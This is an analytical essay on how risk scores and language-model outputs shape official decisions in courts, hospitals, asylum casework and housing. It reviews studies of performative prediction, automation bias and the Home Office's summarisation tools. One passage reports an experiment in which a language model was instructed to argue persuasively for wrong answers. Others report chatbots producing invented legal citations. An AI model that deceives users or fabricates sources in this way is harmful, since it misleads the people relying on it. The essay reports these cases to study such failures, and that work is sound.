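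Reviewers disagree about how sound Véliz's argument is. Martin Cohen's review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), disputes her claim that there are no facts about the future, since two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. He complains that she never defines "quantification", although she gives it a huge role in history, and that her advice amounts to opting out of society. He argues that people who want to stop civilians from being bombed have to care about possible futures and about power. Ethics Unwrapped calls the book worthwhile but looser than her previous one, and finds most of its criticisms of AI familiar though well argued.

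Cohen's example from arithmetic does little to weaken Véliz's case against risk scores, because that case doesn't depend on her view of the future. Even if there is already a fact about whether a defendant will return, the court doesn't know it, and what the court does next may change the result.

### A definition of performative prediction

Researchers in machine learning call a prediction performative if its use changes the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already described the problem in 1928, when he argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false.

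Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the data that result when an institution acts on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the institution uses. Here each model produces its own data, so its true average error, or performative risk, is

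PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Z is a person's recorded facts and outcome, and ℓ measures how wrong the model is about them. A model is performatively optimal if no other has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, where Z comes from D(θ*)

An institution that retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back.

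Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same equations can describe bank lending. Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would default if the bank treated everyone alike. The bank instead charges more to people with high risk scores, which makes it harder for them to repay. Every 10 points of predicted risk above 50% adds 2 points to the actual risk, and every 10 points below 50% subtracts 2.

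| Model | Riskier group: predicted and actual defaults | Safer group: predicted and actual defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70%, 74% | 30%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable, after repeated retraining | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, with the lowest error | 83%, 77% | 17%, 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts match what happens, but 5 of every 100 borrowers in the riskier group default because of those forecasts. A group is easier to predict when nearly everyone in it does the same thing, so the model with the lowest error overstates this group's risk and pushes even more of its members into default.

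This result gives some support to Zuboff and Véliz. A bank that wanted only accurate forecasts would have a reason to make its customers' lives more predictable, even if nobody there intended to control them. However, the result depends on outcomes moving towards the forecast. If a high risk score brought a borrower a cheaper loan or help with budgeting, they would be less likely to default, and the outcome would move away from the forecast.

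Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model have only small effects on people. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) later proved that developers can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react to them, but showed that such forecasts can be useless. For example, suppose each student's chance of passing becomes whatever the teachers expect. If they expect 50% for everyone, half will pass and the forecast will be perfectly calibrated, but it won't help anyone tell which students will pass. If the teachers expected 100% instead, every student would pass.

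In that school, it makes little sense to judge a forecast only by its accuracy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that decision-makers may have to choose between forecasting well and steering people towards better outcomes. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the basic framework compares one model in use with another and has no case in which the institution uses no model. The framework therefore can't define the effect of introducing a tool, which is what a court or hospital most needs to know.

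### When patients die as predicted

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how a hospital could harm patients with a model that seems to work. Their example is hypothetical. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, because it has side effects. It builds a model that predicts from the growth rate of a tumour whether the patient will live another six months, and it stops treating those with poor forecasts. People with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so the model is right about them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken treatment away from the patients it helped most.

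Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre used to treat 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% lived six months, and would have done so without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% lived six months with treatment, but only 20% do without it. When the centre stops treating the second group, deaths within six months rise from 500 to 600. The model's AUC, its ability to rank patients by risk, also rises, from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

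The opposite can happen with a good tool. Suppose a clinic uses a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and gives them a drug. Before the drug, 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group had heart attacks. The drug cuts the high-risk group's rate to 15%.

| Use of the model, per 1,000 patients | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
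| Withhold radiotherapy from those with poor forecasts | 500 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Give a drug to those at high risk | 250 | 125 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

A manager who watched only the AUC would keep the first model and scrap the second.

Checking calibration helps a little. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% do now, so someone might notice that its forecasts have become wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes. A mismatch is therefore a sign that the tool has changed something, for better or worse. But the usual response is to retrain the model, which would then predict 20%. The centre would go on withholding treatment and the forecast would stay correct, so the harmful model would be stable in Perdomo and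 colleagues' terms.

By then the centre's new records contain no patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy, so nobody can learn from them that treatment would have helped. The problem resembles selective labels, except that the centre sees an outcome for every patient. Its records therefore look complete, which makes the missing evidence easier to overlook.

Deference to the tool makes this worse. A doctor who ignores the forecast and treats a patient with a fast-growing tumour creates one of the few records that could show the policy is wrong. If every doctor follows the tool, no such records exist. Doctors who do depart from it may choose unusually strong patients, so the results can't simply be generalised to other patients.

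van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best check is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares how their patients do. Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado followed the same logic when it measured children's injuries instead of the accuracy of the score. A before-and-after comparison would be easier but less reliable. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from American and European medical regulators has concentrated on monitoring how well models predict, which would miss the harm in their example.

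They deliberately worked with a simple case, in which a hospital had treated everyone or no one and the model used one fact with two possible values. Even with ordinary treatment effects, their simulations produced harmful models that looked accurate, but they don't show how often this happens in real hospitals. The danger is realistic wherever an institution gives less to people with poor prospects. Doctors use some prognostic scores for lung cancer this way, withholding treatment they expect to be futile so as not to burden patients with it.

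### Whose choices the tool displaces

Zuboff and Véliz are mostly concerned with the people forecasts describe, while the field studies of judges and caseworkers measure the effect on officials. A tool can displace an official's judgement without taking any choice away from the person being judged. If a judge copies a recommendation to release a defendant, the tool has determined the judge's decision, but the defendant can still decide whether to come back to court.

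A defendant can also lose the chance to prove a prediction wrong when a human makes the decision. A judge who studies the file, rejects the tool's advice and jails the defendant has used her own judgement, but he can no longer show that he would have returned to court, just as if an algorithm had ordered his detention. Judges detained people on their own predictions long before courts had risk scores.

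Surveillance may also change people's behaviour before any official makes a decision. A driver whose insurer monitors her car may brake more gently, which is probably good. In a 2014 study, Brayne found that people who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were more likely to avoid hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep formal records. If fear of surveillance explains this, some people are going without medical care to stay out of databases, and a reviewer can't correct that by overriding a score.

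Better human review therefore addresses only one of these complaints. Giving the cancer doctors more time and authority might help them notice patients who would benefit from radiotherapy. But if they accepted the policy of saving treatment for those likely to live longest, patients with fast-growing tumours would still go without it, and the forecast would still come true.

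## What generated text replaces in a decision

Besides risk scores, officials now use language models that write summaries, drafts and answers. A summary of an interview gives a caseworker no risk estimate and usually no proposed action, so she has nothing to override. But it can replace work that users of risk scores still had to do themselves, such as reading the file.

### Predicting words instead of outcomes

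A language model generates text one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each word that could come next, selects one and repeats the process. For a transcript T and a summary made of the words w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole summary is

P(w₁ | T) × P(w₂ | T, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | T, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". A risk tool instead estimates P(outcome | recorded facts). A language model's summary may be accurate, but nothing in the calculation is an estimate of whether an asylum seeker would be in danger at home. If an official asks for one, the model can generate a number, but only a comparison with known outcomes could show whether the number means anything.

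Errors are also harder to count in generated text. The Public Safety Assessment gives the same defendant the same score every time, and researchers can compare its scores with what defendants went on to do. A generated summary can't be checked against a later outcome, so someone has to compare it with the source. The error rate they find can change with the model, the instructions or the type of document.

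The same transcript can produce different summaries. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reconstructed instructions that the British government might give its summarising tool, sat a mock interview himself and ran the system a hundred times to show how its output varied. His instructions were a guess, so the real tool's output may vary more or less.

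An official can learn little about an individual case from a system's average error rate. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of including each relevant fact in its summary, and an applicant's claim depends on three facts. If omissions are independent, the chance that all three appear is 0.95³, or about 86%. About one such claim in seven would reach the official with at least one essential fact missing. A risk score of 35% at least indicates some uncertainty about the defendant, but a summary with a missing fact can look just like a complete one.

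### A decision step by step

In an asylum claim, the official has to decide whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. The table shows which parts of that work each kind of tool could take over.

| Step | What a score can replace | What generated text can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Interview the applicant | Nothing | Choosing some of the questions |
| Read the record and pick out the important facts | Nothing | Most of it, with a summary |
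| Find the relevant law and country information | Nothing | Most of it, with a chat answer |
| Estimate the risk to the applicant | The estimate | An opinion in words, if the official asks for one |
| Decide how much risk is enough | The choice, if someone attaches a cut-off | The choice, if a draft applies a standard |
| Choose the outcome | The choice, if the official follows a recommendation | The choice, if the official signs a draft that contains one |
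| Write the reasons | Nothing | All of it, with a draft |

Risk scores and generated text differ most in what they replace at the beginning and end of the process. A bail judge with a risk score still has to find out what is in the file and, if the law requires it, explain her decision. A caseworker with a generated summary and draft letter might do neither, even if she chose the outcome herself.

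Writing the reasons can also change the outcome. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a conclusion and couldn't. A language model can write a fluent justification for either outcome, so an official who starts from its draft may never discover that her own reasons don't support her decision.

The Dutch system Casematcher compares a new asylum claim with earlier ones and, like some other text tools, produces neither scores nor prose. *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, published by the immigration-law information service EIN, reports a warning from the Helen Bamber Foundation and academic collaborators that officials may think a story is invented if it closely matches past claims, and unlikely if it doesn't. The official still has to do the difficult part, which is working out what the similarity means.

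### An official who has read only the summary

Suppose an official decides asylum claims alone, without a recommendation from anyone. She thinks carefully and writes her own reasons, but she has read only a generated summary of each interview. One applicant mentioned on page 31 of her transcript that the police had gone to her mother's house looking for her after she fled. The summary includes her arrest two years earlier but not this visit. The official concludes that the police have lost interest in the applicant and refuses the claim.

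Three of the four tests of displacement reveal no problem. The official has the formal authority to decide. Her agreement rate is undefined because the summary contains no recommendation. She could also decide competently without the tool, at least until years of relying on summaries weaken her ability to find the important facts in a transcript.

The remaining test, counterfactual dependence, does detect a possible effect, since she might have granted the claim if she had read the transcript. In many other cases, the summary would contain everything that mattered and her decision would have been the same. But she can't tell which cases are which, and neither can a manager who reads only the summary and her letter.

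The tool has displaced the official's judgement about which facts in an interview matter. It does this in every case, even when the outcome stays the same. She still decides how much weight to give the facts that reach her. This is an extreme form of reshaping, in which a tool changes what an official pays attention to.

When a language model summarises an applicant's file, part of the choice moves to whoever wrote the model's instructions, who decided in general terms what a summary should include. It may be that no one has considered that applicant's facts. People in authority have always relied on summaries, such as clerks' memos to judges and civil servants' briefings to ministers, and a clerk who summarises a file also takes over part of the judge's work. But she has read the file, can explain why she left something out and may lose her job if she does it badly.

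The official might have missed page 31 anyway. Transcripts are long and caseworkers get tired, so a good summary might preserve more of the important facts than a hurried reading. Displacement could then improve her decisions. To find out, an agency could give the same claims to pairs of officials, one with the transcript and one with only the summary, and compare their decisions and the facts they relied on.

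### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two generative text systems in asylum work. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers typed questions by finding and summarising the department's information about applicants' countries. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, states in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that both systems use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

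The main evidence about the tools' effects comes from small pilots in 2024, described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
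| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The government announced that AI could save caseworkers up to an hour per case, which is the sum of the two averages. But the pilots took place in different offices, so they didn't measure how much time a caseworker would save by using both tools.

The summaries saved 23 minutes per transcript, a 32% reduction, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Caseworkers may have read the whole transcript faster because they already knew what the claim was about, and some described the summary as a refresher. Caseworkers may also have skipped parts of the transcript. The evaluation relied on their own reports, which can't show how much of the saving came from reading less.

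### What the pilots could show about quality

The Home Office concluded that neither tool seemed to affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of cases using the department's normal quality-assurance system and approved a similar share from each group. None of the faults they found in the ACS group's decisions was related to the tool.

This makes a disastrous effect less likely, but the pilot was too small to rule out a substantial one. According to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a guide to asylum systems, only 52% of decisions in 2024 met the Home Office's own standards. If the rate was similar in the ACS pilot, even a review of all 429 logged cases would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference between the groups. The reviewers checked only some of those cases, so the actual margin was wider.

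The ACS pilot also tested a safer version of the tool than an ordinary office would use. Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The pilot can't show how often caseworkers would have noticed a bad summary, or what would have happened if they had missed one.

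The summaries were hard to check because they didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript themselves, and some said this reduced the time they saved.

The often-cited finding that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries comes from a survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people. The Home Office also interviewed 11 ACS users, none of whom thought the summary had influenced their decisions. They were in a poor position to know, because someone who hasn't read what a summary leaves out won't notice that the omission influenced her.

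The evaluation of the policy search tool reported only users' opinions about its accuracy, and 79% of the 39 survey respondents were confident in it. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the country documents are themselves summaries, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". The Home Office designed APS so that caseworkers would still have to open the full document. If they do, they can notice when an answer misrepresents the document, but they still can't see what the document itself left out.

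The pilots give reasonable evidence that caseworkers save time, at least by their own account, but little evidence about whether omissions from summaries changed any decisions. The Home Office recommended a larger evaluation after deployment.

### The roll-out and the argument that people still decide

The Home Office gave APS to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. ACS followed on 27 April 2026. A day later, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) defended the tool, saying that caseworkers can't use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence specific to the applicant. Routine quality checks also cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

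If caseworkers follow this rule, they are much better placed than the official who reads only summaries. But the more of the transcript they read, the less time a summary can save. Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers have no duty to check the tools' output against the original material. A caseworker could read the whole transcript, as the minister requires, and still carry a mistake from the summary into her decision because she never compared the two.

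Three barristers had already questioned the legality of the tools in an opinion published in March 2026 as Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The opinion starts from the official's duty to consider all the material facts. Because both tools write new text instead of just organising the evidence, they may "filter out" something crucial. The barristers argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary at the expense of the transcript may ignore relevant evidence or base her decision on a factual mistake, and that a court could find either unlawful.

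That argument depends on how caseworkers use the summaries, but another does not. The barristers think that fairness entitles applicants to know that officials are using AI in their cases and to see what it produced, and that the failure to tell them is likely to be unlawful. Although an applicant can correct the transcript of her interview, she has no chance to correct a summary she doesn't know exists. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, and it isn't a court ruling, but this part of it identifies a missing safeguard, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice that the summary has left out the police visit.

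### Checks after the roll-out

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first assessment and that 30 of 56 failed a second one. Open Rights Group compares these results with the pilot's figure of 9% and concludes that the tool performs worse in live use.

The comparison is suggestive, but it is unclear how the specialists defined a failure or how the two stages fit together. If the second stage was a final decision on doubtful summaries, 30 of the 203 failed (15%). If it found faults in summaries that had passed the first stage, as many as 75 failed (37%). The pilot's reviewers may also have used a more lenient standard.

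Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The precision of an estimated error rate depends more on the number of summaries checked than on the percentage, and a random sample of 203 with a failure rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But the percentage matters a great deal for protecting applicants, because nobody made this check on the other 99.7%. At a failure rate of 15% to 22%, between about 10,000 and 15,500 of the 70,000 summaries would be unfit for use. How many led to a wrong decision depends on how many caseworkers read the transcript closely enough to notice the problems.

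Less is known about APS because the Home Office has stopped testing it, as the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August 2026. There is also no clear evidence that the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group found, according to EIN, that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tools slowed decisions down.

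In October 2026, the independent inspector of borders and immigration asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing subjects for future inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector wouldn't confirm an investigation, but had found the previous year that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the Home Office's asylum tools varied. The Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said it would publish updated evaluations.

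### Federal judges and invented citations

Judges in the United States are also using language models. Researchers contacted 502 federal judges for a survey published in 2026, and 112 replied. About 60% of respondents had used AI in their work, and 22.4% used it weekly or daily. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents that the court filed, and two used it to "make decisions".

The low response rate makes it hard to generalise from these figures. The share of all 502 judges who had used AI would be about 13% if none of the 390 who didn't reply had used it, and 91% if all of them had. The true share is probably well inside that range, but nobody knows which way the replies are biased. Judges who like AI may have been keener to answer, while those who use it in ways that might embarrass them may have chosen not to reply.

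Generated text could still affect judgement often, even though the numbers for drafting and deciding are small. If a judge uses a chat answer to find the relevant precedents, that answer determines which law she considers, even if she writes every word of the opinion. The numbers also leave out any use that judges don't know about, because they can't report it.

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Julien Neals's decision in a New Jersey securities case included made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in schools named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. The judges later told Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern had used ChatGPT in the New Jersey case and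 a law clerk had used Perplexity in the Mississippi one. Both said the documents had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

Either judge could truthfully have said in a survey that he never used AI to draft a ruling. In both cases, generated text had replaced some of the research or writing, and no one checked it as they should have. The lawyers noticed because they could read the rulings and look up the sources, but an asylum applicant who never sees the summary of her interview can't check it.

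Similar mistakes have appeared elsewhere. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). In Canada, a Federal Court judge found that a citation to a non-existent source had undermined a decision against a man who had lived in the country since 2016 (Mach, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, 2026). A false citation is a reason to suspect AI use but doesn't prove it, since people also make mistakes when they copy references.

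Invented citations are probably the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. Counting them reveals little about how often rulings ignore important precedents, because an omission leaves no false sentence for a reader to look up.

### Asking a language model to rank families

Officials could go further and ask a language model to make the judgement itself. *Street-Level AI* (2025), by Gaurab Pokharel and colleagues, tested this with real records of households that needed help with homelessness. The researchers asked language models to decide who should have priority, then compared the models' decisions with one another, with human judgements and with the vulnerability scores that services already use to allocate places.

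The models' rankings were extremely inconsistent. The same model ranked households differently when the researchers ran it again, different models disagreed, and their rankings didn't match the vulnerability scores. But when the researchers presented households in pairs, the models' choices were broadly similar to those of ordinary people.

These findings can both be true. In many pairs, one household is obviously in greater need, but a long list contains many households whose needs are nearly equal. Small changes in how a model compares them can determine who gets the last available home. Suppose 100 families apply for 20 homes, and a second run replaces 5 of the 20 families chosen by the first. The two runs would give the same result for 90 of the 100 families, but whether each of the other 10 got a home would depend on which run the agency used.

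Disagreement with the vulnerability scores is weaker evidence against the models, because those scores reflect earlier choices about which needs should count most and aren't themselves a correct answer. Inconsistency between runs is a more serious problem, since an agency can't justify giving the same family two different answers on the same facts.

To keep the records confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers, which excluded commercial systems such as ChatGPT. The study also predates the models available in late 2026, so its results may not apply to them. Repeating the test would show whether newer models rank families more consistently. An agency could also get a consistent ranking from an old model by running it once and saving the result, but the family in 21st place would still have no better reason for missing out.

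## How far professionals defer to generated text

A caseworker who receives a generated summary may accept it without checking it or verify every line. Researchers have studied this choice mostly with doctors, who have both ignored good advice and followed bad advice.

### An early trial with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

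GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. The doctors may have dismissed good answers from it, or they may have received worse answers because they wrote their instructions to the model unaided, while the researchers had refined theirs. The scores don't show which of these happened. The trial took place in late 2023, when the tool was new to many doctors, and 29 of the 50 taking part had used ChatGPT less than once a month or never.

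### Planted errors

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would defer to wrong advice from a language model. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in critically evaluating a model's output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

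| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the first group on its three unaltered cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones. The effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably even larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

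The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone or only missed the help the other group received. It does show that a 20-hour course and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect them.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then reported a test of a remedy with 72 doctors trained in AI, using ChatGPT-5.1. All the doctors received recommendations containing errors in three of six cases. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic-light colour rating the recommendation's accuracy, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who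 did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The warnings may have made doctors think harder about doubtful cases. Doctors may also have simply followed the traffic light, deferring to a score instead of a text. Testing with planted errors probably also makes the method look better than it is. Other models can easily detect a mistake that ChatGPT would not have made by itself, but they may make the same mistakes that it does make.

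### Why citations help and harm

Many newer systems show the sources behind their answers so that readers can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use these citations. Their system, CORA, answers questions by searching skin-disease guidelines and a textbook, and displays the passages it used. The version in the experiment generated its answers with Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

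Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer with its passages. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Both the benefit and the harm depended on whether a doctor thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both.

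| Doctor's view of the passages | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | Kept her own answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The more willing a person is to give up her own answer, the more often she will adopt correct advice and the less often she will resist wrong advice. When doctors disagreed with CORA, they gave up their own answers 75% of the time if they saw support for its answer in a passage and 25% of the time if they didn't. Whether CORA was right also made some difference, but much less when a passage seemed to support it. In those cases, doctors gave up their own answers 77% of the time if CORA was right and 65% if it was wrong.

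It was reasonable to treat the citations as a sign of quality, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the passages found support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. But a citation makes an answer look as though someone has already checked it, even when the passage is about the right disease without establishing the answer. For example, a paragraph confirming that a drug treats a rash would seem to support prescribing it, even if the question was about a pregnant patient who shouldn't take it.

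The size of this effect is uncertain. Only 23 decisions involved a wrong answer with apparent support, and the 95% interval for how often doctors resisted those answers runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the citations, and doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help. Doctors abandoned 23 right answers, including six that matched CORA's, which suggests that people sometimes change their minds for other reasons.

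Reasons can also help readers find mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists, advised by a language model, each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Advice that explained its reasoning step by step improved their accuracy most. Advice that listed possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Radiologists can check each step of an argument against the scan, but a list gives them less to check and may look thorough because it covers several possibilities.

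### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant as they use it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a set of four experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

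In the third experiment, which used GPT-4.5 and 420 students, the assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others did not. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant argued for a wrong answer. Another group saw only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer without reasons. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

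| | Told the correct answers, assistant right before | Told the correct answers, assistant wrong before | Not told, assistant right before | Not told, assistant wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much less willing to follow an assistant that had misled them. Students who did not learn the answers followed it about as often as one that had been right every time (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as making more mistakes than the always-right one. But on a final question that they were unsure about, 89% adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer, compared with 90% for the always-right one.

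Many officials, such as judges who detain defendants, do not get this kind of feedback. If professionals respond as these students did, they would not learn to distrust a poor assistant even after years of using it.

Professionals may respond differently, because they know their subject and can notice a false statement without being told. The assistant was also unusual, because the researchers had instructed it to persuade and allowed it to lie. An ordinary assistant that makes occasional mistakes would defend them less persistently, although people might also trust it more because of its good answers.

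In these experiments, the one-line message most resembles a bare recommendation from a scoring tool. Across all the groups, 42% of students gave up a confident and correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message. But conversation also helped students tell good advice from bad. Among students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant on the first four questions, 81% switched when it argued for a true answer in conversation and 48% when it argued for a false one. With the one-line message, 25% switched to a true answer and 32% to a false one.

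In the last experiment, participants also chose the adviser's answer more often after discussions with GPT-5 (83%) than after discussions with another participant (65%). The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions, so the result doesn't show that a doctor would trust a model over an experienced colleague. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and 94% of the people who talked to it realised that it was an AI.

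### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

In all these experiments, researchers treat following wrong advice as a failure, which becomes harder to justify as the advice gets better. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had its help. A doctor who copied every answer would have done better on average than one who considered each answer carefully. Even in the 75 disagreements where doctors saw no support in the citations, CORA was right 50 times, while the doctors' final answers were right 40 times.

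The gap is much wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors, and works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases. Generalist doctors with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

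Suppose a doctor who would be right in 36% of the hard cases reviews the system's diagnoses, and that her errors are independent of the system's. In every 1,000 cases, the system would be right and the doctor wrong in 531, and the doctor right and the system wrong in 61. If she kept her own answer in half of those 61 cases, she would do better than the system only if she rejected fewer than 6% of the system's correct diagnoses in the other 531. In the dermatology study, doctors rejected 36% of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

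The doctor would then get the most diagnoses right by deferring to the system. Her review could still be useful if she focused on things she can check better than she can diagnose, such as whether the system used the right patient's blood test. Finding a mistake in an argument can also be easier than reaching the answer unaided. But an institution couldn't count on her to notice that a well-argued diagnosis is wrong.

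MAI-DxO also takes over more than prediction, because it chooses which facts to look for, whereas a risk score uses facts that someone has already recorded. Those choices involve judgement, because a test costs money and may hurt or frighten the patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a version designed to reduce costs scored 81% on the hard cases. Whoever chooses between the two versions decides how much extra testing a small gain in accuracy is worth.

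### What simulated cases leave open

The 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are unusual and instructive. Each had a diagnosis to find, so they can't show how often the system would suggest a rare disease for someone with an ordinary headache. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, describes how the simulation works. The doctor or AI reads a short summary, then questions another language model, which reveals findings only when asked. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes leave before they are tested.

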